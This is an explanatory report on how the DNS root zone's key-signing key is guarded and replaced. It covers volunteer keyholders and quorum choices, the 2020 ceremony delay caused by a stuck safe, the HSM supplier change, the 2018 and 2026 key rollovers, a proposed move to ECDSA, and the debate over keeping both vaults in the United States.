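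If the operator introduces a new key and signs it with the old one, most resolvers will accept it by default. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* describes how a resolver trusts a new key after seeing it in the root, signed by the current key, for some time. Software vendors also deliver new trust anchors in their regular updates. People who wanted to refuse the new key would have to notice the problem, agree that it was serious, and change their settings before their resolvers accepted the key.

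Refusal is most powerful when the old key is lost and cannot sign its successor. Resolver operators then have to install the new anchor by hand, so doing nothing amounts to refusing. The operator aims to publish an interim key within 48 hours and must give at least 30 days' notice before the root depends on it. Even this may be too short for willing resolver operators, since *DNSSEC Key Restore* (Obser and Pels, 2025) notes that distributing a new root trust anchor takes considerably longer than a signature lasts. Slow adoption would put pressure on ICANN, but it would first harm those who refused. PTI warns that a resolver without the new anchor will stop working, so its owner would have to install the key, turn off signature checking, or leave users unable to look up names.

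The threat of refusal may therefore deter the operator from openly and permanently taking over the root, since a KSK that large networks rejected would be of little use. It does much less to prevent a single improper signature, which could cause harm before anyone organised a response.

Real joint control would require the officers to hold something that the operator could not get by drilling open their safe deposit boxes. The operator could, for example, have the officers choose secret PINs or let them take their cards home. It would also have to give up the power to introduce a replacement key by itself, since it could otherwise bypass the officers. With these changes, however, a disaster affecting five of the seven officers at each site could stop the root from working.

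The pandemic alone would not have had that effect. The officers could not travel, but the operator could still reach them, and they were willing to help. A system that let them approve a signing from home could have kept the root signed while preserving their veto. Davies raised a similar possibility that April, asking whether the operator should rely less on bringing people together and more on "logical sharing of essential elements".

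## Who holds the keys, and how many must take part?

The operator chooses all 21 of the DNS root's outside keyholders (14 Crypto Officers and seven Recovery Key Share Holders). IANA calls both groups Trusted Community Representatives because their task is to assure the internet community that the key is managed properly.

### How the operator chooses them

Anyone may apply at any time by sending a statement of interest. When a seat falls vacant, the operator reviews the statements on file. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, the operator wants people of integrity and sound judgement who understand the DNS, can communicate in English and will serve without pay. Deep technical knowledge is not the main requirement. The operator also tries to cover as many regions and cultures as the other criteria allow. ICANN's human resources department helps with a background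 check, and the operator keeps a pool of vetted reserves to fill vacancies.

Applicants for the first selection, in 2010, also needed three references from well-known people in the field. Martinez Cagnazzo (2025) recalls in *15 Years Safeguarding the Internet Root* that finding them was a challenge. One came from the head of LACNIC, where Martinez Cagnazzo later worked. A process like this relies on reputation within one professional community, so a stranger would find it hard to get in under false pretences. But the people chosen are also likely to know one another and attend the same meetings.

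Nobody from PTI, ICANN or Verisign may serve. The rules in IANA's *Launch TCR Selection* (2010) also excluded anyone affiliated with the US Department of Commerce. The current criteria have dropped that exclusion and do not bar employees of any government. However, IANA's key management policy requires the officers to come from separate organisations, so a single employer should not be able to supply a quorum.

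The operator picks its own witnesses, which is the weak point. It keeps its discussions of candidates confidential and can dismiss an officer who attends no ceremony for a year. An operator that wanted compliant officers could favour them without breaking any published rule, although outsiders would see the names and could object.

### What the volunteers do, and who pays

A Crypto Officer travels to one or two ceremonies a year, looks after the metal key in between, and reports to the technical community on whether each ceremony went properly. Officers must also keep their passports, and any US visas they need, ready for an emergency. According to IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, an emergency ceremony is expected to take place 48 to 72 hours after the announcement.

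Recovery Key Share Holders travel less but must guard a secret. IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* explains that, for the yearly inventory, each holder usually sends the operator a photograph of the share with a secret phrase the operator supplied. The phrase shows that the photograph is recent. A photograph cannot show that the card still works, so every five years the holder also brings the card to a ceremony for testing or updating.

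According to IANA's 2022 procedure, the operator has no contract that obliges the volunteer officers to do any of this. It therefore cannot compel an officer to attend in an emergency. An officer who suspects that something is wrong can also stay away without breaching a contract, and this is the only real power the officers have.

At first the volunteers paid all their own costs. ICANN's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) explains that this was to keep them independent of ICANN, and raises the question of whether reimbursing them would weaken that independence. The old rule favoured people with money or a generous employer. The operator began to support existing representatives' travel in 2014 and extended the offer to new ones in 2017, according to IANA's *Changes to TCR selection process* (2017). The support now includes flights,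 accommodation and a stipend for incidental costs, though volunteers can still pay for themselves. This widens the field of candidates but creates a small financial link between the operator and the people who watch it.

### The 21 seats

IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* names everyone who has held a seat since 2010. The table below summarises its current list.

| Group | Countries listed for current holders | Replacements since 2010 | Founding members still serving |
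|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto Officers, Culpeper | Australia, Chile, Czechia, Sri Lanka, Sweden, United States, Zimbabwe | 8 | 0 |
| Crypto Officers, El Segundo | Brazil, Germany, Iceland, Mauritius, Philippines, Sweden, Tanzania | 7 | 1 |
| Recovery Key Share Holders | China, Czechia, Denmark, New Zealand, Trinidad and Tobago, United States (two seats) | 4 | 3 |

There have been 19 replacements, and four founding members remain. Five of the replacements took their seats between 2013 and 2017, none in the next four years, and 14 between 2022 and 2025. Ten of the 19 were already on ICANN's reserve list in 2010, so for many years the operator largely chose from its first round of applicants.

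The list covers 17 countries. The United States has three seats, but no country has two Crypto Officers at the same site, so even if officers acted for their countries, no country could activate the key with its own officers alone. This spread is not guaranteed, because the criteria include diversity but set no limit for each country. Two of the seven Culpeper officers were from the United States until 2023, and two of the seven at El Segundo were from Uruguay between 2016 and 2022. Five of the 12 reserves are from the United States and three are from the Netherlands, which may make the present spread harder to keep.

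Counting countries individually also overlooks alliances. Three recovery share holders can block a recovery from backup, and the United States and New Zealand, which are close intelligence partners, together have three recovery seats. China has one recovery seat and no Crypto Officer. Russia had a Crypto Officer from 2010 to 2023 and now has no seat. The list does not give reasons for departures, so it is not evidence that politics played a part.

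Even the country codes are ambiguous. One IANA page describes the published country as the representative's country of residence, and another as the country of citizenship. In April 2020 the list had one El Segundo officer under Portugal and one under Iceland, but The Register's account of where the officers were based included neither country, though it did include Spain and the eastern United States. At Culpeper, three officers lived in the United States that spring, although the list showed only two Americans. Citizenship may be the better guide to an officer's loyalties, but residence determines which police force can come to the officer's home and which borders the officer must cross to reach a ceremony.

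The keyholders are engineers and other members of the technical community who serve as individuals, not as national delegates. No government appoints, instructs or can recall them. Having a Chinese share holder gives China's government no extra say over the root key unless it puts pressure on that person. The ceremonies' long record therefore shows that professionals from many countries can share a task for years, but it is much weaker evidence that their governments could.

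### Passing on a seat

The first representatives agreed to serve for one year, but most stayed far longer. Since 2017 the operator has been able to retire a Crypto Officer after five years, normally starting with the longest-serving. Three current officers, all at El Segundo, have served longer than that. Recovery Key Share Holders have no term limit, which may help explain why three of the four remaining founders are in that group. Martinez Cagnazzo, who stepped down in 2025, wrote that it was time to make room for other candidates.

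The operator retires at most one officer per scheduled ceremony. With four ceremonies a year, replacing all 14 this way would take at least three and a half years, so newcomers always work beside experienced officers. The limit would also slow an operator that wanted to replace officers with friends. Each site hosts two ceremonies a year, so installing three new officers at one site through retirements would take at least a year.

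At the handover, the old and new officers meet in the vault. The old officer and the ceremony administrator open the deposit box, and both officers check its contents. Staff then replace the lock or assign the new officer a different box, and the new officer receives two new metal keys and tries both. The old officer's key no longer opens the box in use. If an officer vanishes or loses the key, staff force the box open and fit a new lock.

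Recovery shares are harder to hand over because the secret changes hands. The old holder brings the card in its sealed bag to any convenient place, where the administrator and witness check the bag's number and the new holder checks the seal. The share stays the same, so a former holder who had copied it would still have a valid copy. To make that copy useless, the operator would have to issue new shares of a new protecting key and destroy every backup made under the old one. All seven holders must attend for new shares to be issued, which is too cumbersome at every change of personnel, so in practice the operator relies on the tamper-evident bag to protect against old copies.

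### Choosing the quorum

A low quorum makes it more likely that enough keyholders will turn up, but also that enough will be dishonest to form a quorum on their own. The table shows both effects, assuming that holders are independent and that each is available 90% of the time and has a 5% chance of being dishonest.

| Quorum | Chance that enough are available | Chance that enough are dishonest | Number who can block |
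|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 72.9% | 1 in 8,000 | 1 |
| 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 1 in 140 | 2 |
| 5-of-7 | 97.4% | 1 in 170,000 | 3 |
| 3-of-7 | 99.98% | 1 in 270 | 5 |

For three-of-three, the chance that all three holders are available is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. For five-of-seven, the chance that enough holders are available is the sum of the chances that exactly seven (47.8%), six (37.2%), or five (12.4%) are available. Three-of-seven fails only when at least five holders are missing, which happens about once in 5,700 attempts.

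Having more keyholders helps with both reliability and security. Five-of-seven is about as reliable as two-of-three, but the chance that enough holders are dishonest to misuse the key is about 1,200 times lower. It requires finding, vetting and flying in four more people. The root uses three-of-seven for routine signings, where availability matters most, and accepts the lower reliability of five-of-seven for recoveries, which are rarer and more dangerous.

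The 99.98% figure overstates the chance that enough officers will arrive for a ceremony, because the operator aims to bring only four of the seven to the site. The fourth is a spare in case a flight is delayed. If each officer had a 90% chance of arriving, at least three of the four would arrive only 94.8% of the time. Officers who have confirmed and booked are more dependable than that, and at 98% each the figure rises to 99.8%.

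### The cryptologists' lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), an academic society for cryptographers, ran its 2025 election on Helios, an online voting system that encrypts ballots. The three members of the election committee were trustees, and each held part of the key material for decrypting the result. Decryption required all three, so that no two could collude to read individual votes or learn the outcome.

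One trustee, Moti Yung, then permanently lost a private key. The association's statement, reproduced in *When your security is too secure*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and reported that nobody could now obtain the final tally. As heise online's *WTF* remarked, the cryptographers had evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out.

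The association immediately started a new election and changed the rule to two-of-three. Yung resigned as trustee, according to Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025). Under the new rule, one lost key can no longer stop a count, but any two trustees can decrypt the votes without the third, which the old rule prevented. With only three trustees, the association had to accept one risk or the other. It could ask its members to vote again, but replacing a key that machines around the world already trust is much harder.

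A lost key is also more serious than a missed flight, because losses build up. If each of seven share holders has a 2% chance of losing their share in any year, and nobody checks, there is a 12% chance that fewer than five shares are left after ten years. Finding and replacing every lost share once a year would reduce the chance of falling below five at any point in the decade to about 0.3%. This is the argument for the root's yearly photographs. IANA starts planning a new set of shares once more than one is missing. With two gone, all five remaining holders would have to take part, so the root would have the same weakness as the cryptologists' election.

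### When keyholders fail together

The quorum figures are valid only if the holders' absences are independent. Illness in Stockholm doesn't make an officer in Santiago more likely to be absent, but a closed US border affects officers in both cities.

If there is a 1% chance that closed borders will keep every officer away from a ceremony, the chance that a three-of-seven quorum fails rises from 1 in 5,700 to about 1 in 100. Appointing more officers from abroad would not help, because the same closure would stop them too. Officers who live near the site would help, but the host state could reach them more easily.

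Pandemic travel restrictions in 2020 effectively turned the three-of-seven quorum at Culpeper into three-of-three. Geographic diversity protects the key against pressure from any one country but makes every signing depend on international travel.

Less dramatic causes can also affect several officers at once. Officers from one profession may all want to attend the same conference, and a new visa rule could exclude officers of several nationalities. Cards from the same faulty batch could fail together even if every officer is present.

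### The safe that would not open

Ceremony 40 ran into trouble in February 2020 even though enough officers were present. It was due to begin in El Segundo at 1 p.m. on 12 February. The day before, staff were replacing the locks on both safes because the manufacturer had stopped supporting the old model. They replaced the first lock without difficulty. To replace the second, on the safe that held HSMs, they had to open the old lock one last time. According to Davies, in *Root KSK Updates*, the lock indicated that the combination was correct, but the bolt did not move.

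Some readers of Schneier's blog post *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe* (2020) suspected a break-in or a cover story. Davies replied in the comments that outside representatives had been present for the maintenance. The operator's staff were therefore not the only witnesses to what had happened.

The operator postponed the ceremony, briefed the representatives on the repair plan and hired a locksmith. APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account by one of the officers, describes drilling as the manufacturer's remedy for this fault. The job was supposed to take a few hours but took about 20 over two days, partly because the drilling triggered the lock's anti-burglary mechanisms. Staff guarded the site in shifts, and the cameras recorded the work.

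The ceremony began at 5 p.m. on Saturday 15 February, a little over three days late. Davies counted a four-day delay, which matches the dates in universal time, by which it was already 16 February. The participants skipped some optional steps and signed the keys for April to June, more than six weeks before that quarter began. Internet users noticed nothing. The Register called this the first delay to a ceremony in ten years.

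A better quorum would not have prevented the delay, because each site has one equipment safe and a single stuck bolt can stop a signing however many officers attend. If such a fault had a 1% chance at each ceremony, it would be more than 50 times as likely to stop a signing as a shortage of officers under the independent three-of-seven model. Rescheduling did depend on the officers, who had come for two days at most. The ceremony could go ahead that weekend only because three of them were able to stay.

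The operator did not need its fallback site in Culpeper, which IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) described as a complete replica of the El Segundo site. Moving there would have solved the problem with the safe, but the three Crypto Officers waiting in California had no keys to the boxes in Virginia, because nobody may serve as a Crypto Officer at both sites. The operator would have had to bring in at least three of Culpeper's seven officers, or drill again.

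## How are the hardware and the key replaced?

A locksmith can open a stuck safe in two days, but replacing the HSMs inside the safes takes much longer. When their maker left the business in 2023, the operator needed more than three years to move the root to another company's devices, and every resolver that checks signatures needed a new key.

### A key that could not leave its machines

The root's HSMs were a model called the Keyper. Davies wrote in April 2023 that the manufacturer was ending production and had no successor product. ICANN had chosen the Keyper partly because it was the only viable device to reach Level 4 of FIPS 140-2, the highest grade in the US government's standard for such hardware. A Keyper could transfer the root key in encrypted form to another Keyper, but it had no function for transferring the key to another maker's device.

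This restriction makes a stolen backup harder to use. A thief with a Keyper backup and enough shares still needs a working Keyper, whereas a key that can move to any brand of HSM could be loaded into any available one. The restriction also means there is no export function for a dishonest insider to misuse. However, the key can last only as long as compatible machines are available.

With an exportable key, the operator could have changed supplier at a single ceremony without affecting resolvers. But everyone present would have had to believe that the exported file went only into the new HSM, and a hidden copy would have worked on other people's equipment for as long as resolvers trusted the key. Parties who distrust one another therefore have good reason to prefer a key that cannot be exported, provided that they can replace it when the hardware is no longer available, as the root's operator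 had to do.

The operator first made sure the old machines would last. Davies planned to keep the Keypers running for at least five more years by buying spares and exploring whether old units could be reconditioned with new batteries. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, a calendar of past and planned events, shows that the operator put three more of the discontinued machines into service after the announcement, two in Culpeper in November 2023 and one in El Segundo in February 2024.

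Verisign had the same problem with the hardware for its zone signing key. ICANN's rules strictly separate the people who guard the two keys, but this doesn't protect either key from problems with a supplier they share.

A month before this news, the operator had announced that it would create the next root key, which it expected to use from about 2025 to 2029. It created this key, KSK-2023, on Keypers in April as planned, because it would have had fewer options without the key if it found no new supplier. In July, as staff prepared to copy the key to the second site, the operator decided to leave it out of the trust anchor files from which software makers take the root's keys. IANA's *Update on Hardware Security Modules and Rollover Plans for the Root Zone KSK* explained that the operator would probably abandon KSK-2023 and make another key on new hardware.

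The operator created KSK-2024 in Culpeper on 26 April 2024, on HSMs from Thales, a French company. Staff loaded a copy into the new machines in El Segundo that July. Abandoning KSK-2023 had wasted little more than some work at two ceremonies, because no resolver relied on it. If software makers had already built KSK-2023 into their products, the operator would have had to guard or revoke a key it would never use.

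The Thales devices have a lower security grade than the Keypers. ICANN's rules for the root now accept Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, the standard that replaced FIPS 140-2. Broadly, a Level 3 device must react when someone opens its covers, while a Level 4 device needs a protective shell that detects an intrusion from any direction. Accepting Level 3 weakens the physical protection, but insisting on Level 4 had left the root dependent on one company's decision to stay in business. The weaker protection matters less in a guarded building, since a burglar who could drill into an HSM undisturbed would already have got past the cage, the cameras and the safe, though it would matter more against someone who controls the building.

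The operator destroyed two old modules in Culpeper in April 2026 and two in El Segundo that August. It could not destroy all the old modules, because the outgoing key was still needed and existed only in Keypers and their backups.

### How a rollover works

Replacing a key is harder at the root of the DNS than lower down. The owner of a domain such as example.com gives the new key's fingerprint to the registry for .com, which publishes it for resolvers to find. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) points out that the root has nothing above it to do this. The root's operator therefore has to get the new key into machines that it does not own and mostly cannot identify.

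Replacing the key starts with publishing the new key beside the old one. KSK-2024 appeared in the root zone on 11 January 2025, in a set of keys signed by the old KSK, but was not yet used to sign anything. A resolver that updates itself automatically detected the new key, checked the old key's signature on the set, and started a timer that had to run out before it would trust the new key.

A resolver had to wait 30 days before trusting the new key, as Wessels and Arends explain in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. The wait protects against someone who has stolen the old key. The thief could sign a key set that includes a key of their own, and if resolvers accepted new keys immediately, one forged reply would be enough to make a resolver trust the thief's key permanently. The wait forces the thief to keep forging replies to the same resolver for a month, because the resolver abandons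 the count if it receives one genuine reply without the thief's key. Resolvers that had followed the root since 11 January 2025 could trust KSK-2024 from 10 February.

The operator then waited another 20 months, which gave the owners of resolvers that do not update themselves time to add the key.

At the switch, the new key starts signing the key set in place of the old one. A resolver that trusts both keys keeps working, but one that trusts only the old key can no longer verify anything in the root and stops answering its users' queries, including those for sites that have never used DNSSEC. Resolvers fail at different times, because each may keep a copy of the key set for up to 48 hours before fetching a new one.

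The last stage is revocation. The old key is still in the resolvers' lists, so anyone who obtained a copy could deceive them. The operator publishes the old key once more with a flag that marks it as revoked, and resolvers that update themselves delete it permanently. The old key has to sign this notice, because otherwise anyone could revoke it. The operator therefore needed a working Keyper even after the new key took over. The root's old key is due for revocation on 11 January 2027, and the signatures for that quarter were on the agenda of ceremony 63, on 12 November 2026. The operator plans to delete the key from its hardware in April 2027, four years after the maker's exit became public.

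All these changes fall on the 11th of a month because Verisign's requests divide each quarter into ten-day slots. The second slot starts on the 11th, and by then the previous quarter's ZSK has left the key set, which makes room for the change.

### The rollovers of 2018 and 2026

The operator has replaced the root key twice.

| Stage | First rollover | Second rollover |
|---|---|---|
| New key created | 27 October 2016 | 26 April 2024 |
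| New key published in the root | July 2017 | 11 January 2025 |
| Switch | 11 October 2018, a year late | 11 October 2026 |
| Old key revoked | January 2019 | Due 11 January 2027 |
| Time the old key had been in use at the switch | 8 years | 8 years |

*A successful root KSK rollover*, by SIDN Labs, the research arm of the Dutch domain registry, quotes the rule in force at the first rollover, under which the operator would schedule a replacement "as required, or after 5 years of operation". Both keys served for eight years, and no outside body made the operator keep to five. ICANN's slides for a June 2026 meeting of NOG.FI, a Finnish group of network operators, show that the operator had been preparing the second rollover for 2021, but the pandemic and then the loss of the HSMs delayed it.

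The first delay had a different cause. In 2017, some resolvers had begun reporting to the root servers which trust anchors they held, so for the first time anyone could see before a switch which of them were ready. According to CircleID's *Unexpected Effects of the 2018 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2019), the best data available showed that a small percentage of resolvers had not picked up the new key. ICANN therefore postponed the switch about two weeks before it was due.

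Verisign supported the postponement in *A Closer Look at Postponing of Root Zone KSK Rollover Decision* (CircleID, 2017). It treated the reports as a lower bound on the damage. This makes sense because only fairly new software sent reports, and a neglected resolver was likely to be running something older. Verisign also saw no urgent cryptographic or operational reason to change the key. Waiting had almost no downside, while going ahead might have cut off an unknown number of people. Postponing would have been much harder to justify if someone had stolen the key.

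The reports were a poor guide because they counted resolvers, so a forgotten test machine counted as much as a resolver that serves a million customers. ICANN called the signals "confusing" in *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018) and "noisy" in slides from 2026. Its board approved a new date in September 2018, and the switch took place at 16:00 UTC on 11 October.

APNIC's *Analyzing the KSK roll* (2018) includes data from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices that volunteers host. Over the 48 hours after the switch, the resolvers these devices use gradually replaced the old signature with the new one as their stored copies expired. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018), issued four days after the switch, reports finding no significant number of users with lasting problems. The damage came nowhere near the level at which the community had agreed that the operator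 should reverse the switch. The postponement may have been unnecessary, or the extra year of warnings may have prevented problems.

Revoking the old key in January 2019 had looked harmless, but requests for the root's key set then rose to 75 times their earlier level and made up about 7% of all traffic at Verisign's root servers. This happened three months after ICANN had declared the switch a success. The servers coped and users did not notice, but the effect surprised the people who had watched the rollover most closely.

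Readiness looked better before the second switch. In July 2026, ICANN reported that more than 95% of reporting resolvers had adopted KSK-2024. As in 2017, the figure leaves out resolvers that do not report and does not show how many people depend on those that do. Branscombe (2026), in *Key change*, described a newer risk, AI-written code that sets up its own DNS configuration. Updating the resolver software does not help a program that contains its own copy of the old key.

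The new key began signing at 14:00 universal time on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement of 15 October that the switch was complete and had gone as planned. ICANN had received reports that some systems were affected and was still assessing them. By then, two days had passed for the stored copies to expire and two more for complaints to arrive, so a large failure would have been noticed. Given what happened in 2019, January's revocation will be the better test of whether the whole rollover went smoothly.

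### Four outcomes signed in advance

If the switch had gone badly, the operator could not have waited for the next quarterly ceremony, and even an emergency ceremony takes two or three days to assemble. The operator therefore had the alternatives signed in advance, in the four runs of ceremony 62 in August 2026. IANA labels the phases of the rollover with letters in the logs. Phase C would be the arrangement before January 2025, when the root contained only the old key. In phase D, the root contained both keys, and the old one was used for signing. Phase E was to begin on 11 October, according to *IETF126 Vienna Public Agenda*, notes from a meeting of the root server operators.

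| Label in the log | What the root would contain | When it would be useful |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, D to E | Both keys, with the new one signing from 11 October | The switch goes ahead |
| Extend, D to D | Both keys, with the old one signing all quarter | ICANN postpones the switch |
| Back-out, E to D | Both keys, with the old one signing again | The switch cuts off too many users |
| Back-out, C to C | The old key only | Something is wrong with the new key itself |

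Once the HSMs were active, producing the alternatives took little time. The file names show that the four runs began within 16 minutes of one another. Verisign would only have had to publish a different file to turn back in October. The resolvers that had failed would have recovered when they next fetched the key set, and the others would have kept working.

The spare signatures were also less dangerous than those of 2020, when the operator signed nine months ahead. This time, all four sets covered the same quarter and should have contained only genuine keys.

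The arrangement moves a decision outside the ceremony. The Crypto Officers helped sign all four outcomes in August, and ICANN and Verisign could choose among them in October without asking the officers again. That hardly matters for the root, where everybody wants the same result. Rival states might care a great deal about who chooses, and they would need to agree on the conditions for each outcome before signing any of them.

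For three months after the switch to the new key, resolvers still trust the old one, so the operator can return to it. The operator then revokes the old key, and resolvers that receive the revocation notice will never accept that key again. The switch is the riskiest moment for users, but the operator has three months to look for problems before the change becomes irreversible.

### From RSA to ECDSA

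Both rollovers replaced one RSA key with another. The root has used the RSA signature method since 2010 and has never changed algorithms. In February 2026, ICANN asked for comments on a plan to move the root to ECDSA P-256, a method based on elliptic curves. In *SAC133* (Hardaker, 2026), ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee supports the change and considers a clear and predictable process for changing algorithms essential to the root's long-term security.

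ECDSA is attractive mainly because its keys and signatures are small. DNS questions and answers normally travel as single packets over a simple protocol called UDP. If an answer is too big, networks have to split it, and the pieces sometimes get lost. The resolver can ask again over TCP, which handles answers of any length, but setting up the connection takes time and adds work for the server. APNIC puts the useful limit at 1,210 bytes.

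The root's answer about its own keys has about 28 bytes of overhead, plus 275 bytes for each RSA key and 286 for each RSA signature. Normally it holds one KSK, one ZSK and one signature, for a total of 864 bytes. A second KSK, as in a rollover, brings it to 1,139 bytes. At the turn of a quarter, when there is also a second ZSK, it reaches 1,414 bytes and no longer fits. The table gives the sizes for ECDSA and for ML-DSA-44, one of the quantum-resistant methods that NIST has standardised.

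| Method | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Answer with two keys and one signature (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 2,048-bit | 260 | 256 | 864 |
| ECDSA P-256 | 64 | 64 | 280 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 5,132 |

Moving from one signing method to the other is difficult because a zone that lists keys for both must sign all its data with both, so that resolvers which understand only one can still check it. Verisign's ZSK would have to change along with the KSK, and every signed answer from the root would carry double signatures during the transition. For example, the root's reply to a query for a nonexistent name typically contains three signatures and is around 1,000 bytes. Three more signatures from ECDSA would bring it to nearly 1,300 bytes, though replies would be smaller than they are now once only the ECDSA signatures remained.

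ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2026) counts 12 submissions, which ranged from broad support to technical concerns. Wessels (2026) amended Verisign's comment on the last day to address how the ZSK's length affects the size of the root servers' answers. The length matters because the ZSK makes most of the root's signatures. A 3,072-bit RSA key would add 128 bytes to each signature, and so 384 bytes to the reply about a missing name, which carries three signatures. A key shorter than 2,048 bits would leave room for the second set of signatures, but it would be weaker while Verisign used it.

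A more basic objection is that a sufficiently large quantum computer would break ECDSA as well as RSA, and probably ECDSA first, because its keys are shorter. The root would then go through one difficult transition and soon have to begin another. The committee's argument for a predictable process is a fair reply, since the first change of algorithm is safer with a method that resolvers already support well than with one whose answers are six times as large as today's.

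Engineers have not yet settled how the DNS would carry quantum-resistant signatures. APNIC's *DNS topics at IETF 127*, a digest from late 2026, asks whether resolvers should stop requesting signature data they do not need, or whether much heavier use of TCP is unavoidable. CircleID's *What a Decade of DNS Query Data Tells Us* uses domain registries' monthly reports to ICANN, which count the queries they receive over UDP and TCP, to judge how ready the DNS is for heavier TCP use.

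The root needs a quantum-resistant key only before a quantum computer can break the current one. Its signatures expire within three weeks, so a machine built in ten years could not exploit today's signatures. Secret messages need protection much earlier, because someone can record them now and decrypt them later. But replacing the root key is slow. The operator plans to create the next one, KSK-2027, on 30 April 2027 and to bring in six new HSMs the same day. KSK-2024 will have taken 33 months from its creation to the revocation of its predecessor. At that pace, KSK-2027 would finish replacing KSK-2024 in January 2030. If KSK-2027 is an ECDSA key, a quantum-resistant successor introduced after that would not take over until the 2030s.

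## Does it matter that both vaults are in the United States?

The location matters mainly because the US government could close or seize both vaults at once. It matters less for other kinds of pressure, because ICANN, PTI and Verisign are all US corporations and an American court could give them orders even if the root key were in Switzerland.

### How the key came to be there

When ICANN and Verisign first signed the root in July 2010, the US government oversaw both. ICANN worked under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce. The Internet Governance Project's *Securing the Root* (2007), a proposal by academics, describes the procedure for changing the root in those years. ICANN checked each request, the Department of Commerce authorised it, and Verisign edited the file. The department's authorisation had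 no technical purpose. NTIA's *IANA Functions Contract* also made ICANN responsible for creating and using the KSK, in collaboration with NTIA and Verisign.

This arrangement was controversial even before the root was signed. In November 2006, 30 experts in eight countries received a draft specification for signing the root. The US Department of Homeland Security had commissioned the draft. The Internet Governance Project reported that it was marked "not for further distribution" but appeared on a public mailing list. According to a Syracuse University press release, the news raised fears that the US government planned to control the internet's "master keys".

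The US government renewed ICANN's contract in July 2012 for up to seven years, as Intellectual Property Watch's *US Awards Contract For Key Internet Function To ICANN* (2012) reported. But in March 2014 NTIA announced that it would give up its role, and it let the contract expire on 30 September 2016. The Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* had concluded that the contract arguably gave NTIA more influence over ICANN than any other government.

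The transition created PTI to do the technical work. Digital Watch's *IANA transition and ICANN accountability* notes that the transition did not change ICANN's legal jurisdiction. The US government lost its rights under the contract but kept the powers that any country has over companies and buildings on its territory.

### The plan for several keys

In *Securing the Root*, Brenden Kuerbis and Milton Mueller (2007) proposed signing the root without any government's involvement. Several non-governmental organisations, called root key operators, would each have their own KSK, replacing the single KSK.

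Each operator would create its own KSK and ZSK and send the public halves to Verisign. Verisign would combine all the public keys into one set, and every operator would sign the set with its KSK. Each operator would then sign a copy of the root zone with its own ZSK, and Verisign would merge the copies into one file with everyone's signatures. Each operator would also publish its own trust anchor, and the owner of a resolver would need only one of them, from any operator, to check the root.

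This is a 1-of-n quorum. If a government shut down the operator on its territory, resolvers could rely on the others. But one dishonest operator could sign a false root by itself. Kuerbis and Mueller proposed audits to prevent this. Verisign would compare the signed copies before publishing them, and the operators would check the merged file in case Verisign had changed something.

Audits would protect the published file, but a dishonest operator could send forged answers directly to a few chosen resolvers. Choosing a more trustworthy operator's trust anchor would not help a resolver much, because every operator signs the set that contains everyone's ZSKs. Under normal DNSSEC rules, a resolver accepts data signed by any key in that set, so with five operators in five countries, each resolver would depend on the honesty of all five.

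People who commented on the proposal were concerned instead about who would settle disagreements. One thought the operators would have little choice but to sign whatever Verisign sent them. Another, Thierry Moreau, argued that if Verisign could decide which operator had gone "rogue", it would have authority over all of them. He suggested that Verisign should follow a mechanical rule, publish any disagreement as it stood, and turn DNSSEC off if too few operators cooperated. The Internet Governance Project replied that contracts between the parties would deal with disputes.

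The plan would also have made the root's responses much larger. With today's RSA keys, the response about the root's own keys would be 1,700 bytes with two operators and 2,536 with three, well over the useful limit of 1,210. Engineers have since tried a root signed by several organisations, but only on test networks.

In September 2008, ICANN and Verisign sent the US government rival proposals. Verisign's, as summarised by the Internet Governance Project, kept the Department of Commerce's role and divided control of a single KSK among the 12 organisations that ran the root servers, any five of which could authorise a signature. Unlike the present system, this would have been real joint control, but it would have done little to reassure other governments. Nine of the 12 organisations were American, and three of those were part of the US government. The three foreign organisations could not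 have authorised a signature by themselves, nor could they have blocked one, which would have taken eight organisations.

The US government chose a single KSK at ICANN and a ZSK at Verisign, with the outside volunteers as witnesses. Technical objections may have counted against Kuerbis and Mueller's plan, but the bigger problem was probably political. The plan's main purpose was to remove the US government from the process, and the US government decided how to sign the root.

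### What the contract requires

PTI works under ICANN's *IANA Naming Function Contract* (2016), which took effect when the US government's contract ended. Section 4.2 keeps much of the government's old wording about location. Part (a) requires PTI to be "wholly U.S. owned and operated" and incorporated in California. Part (b) requires PTI to perform its work on the root in the United States and to be able to show that "all primary operations and systems" will stay there.

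Signing with the KSK is part of that work, so holding regular ceremonies abroad would appear to breach the first requirement. Keeping a spare HSM abroad is more debatable, because a machine used only in a disaster might not count as a primary system.

Another clause, 5.2(a), requires at least two widely separated sites within the United States. This is a minimum, so a third site could be in another country. Moving the Culpeper or El Segundo vault abroad would be harder to reconcile with the clause, because it would leave only one vault in the United States.

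ICANN can change these restrictions because it controls PTI, and the two can amend the contract in writing. ICANN can also amend it alone to carry out an approved recommendation from one of the reviews that its bylaws require every five years. According to slides from ICANN (2025), such a recommendation needs a supermajority in two councils, one for generic domains such as .com and one for country domains such as .fr, before it goes to the board. The contract does not require the US government's consent.

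### A keyholder asks for a review

In April 2025, George Michaelson, one of the Crypto Officers at Culpeper, asked ICANN to reconsider the location. He made the request in a private capacity in *A response to "Second IANA Naming Function Review Team (IFR2) Initial Report"* (2025). He was concerned that the internet community had had to accept a decision from a different time. He had no complaint about the staff, whom he had watched at work. When he had raised the location years earlier, people told him privately that ICANN had considered a site outside the continental United States but had not thought it expedient. He knew of no substantive public discussion since then, and no procedure for starting one.

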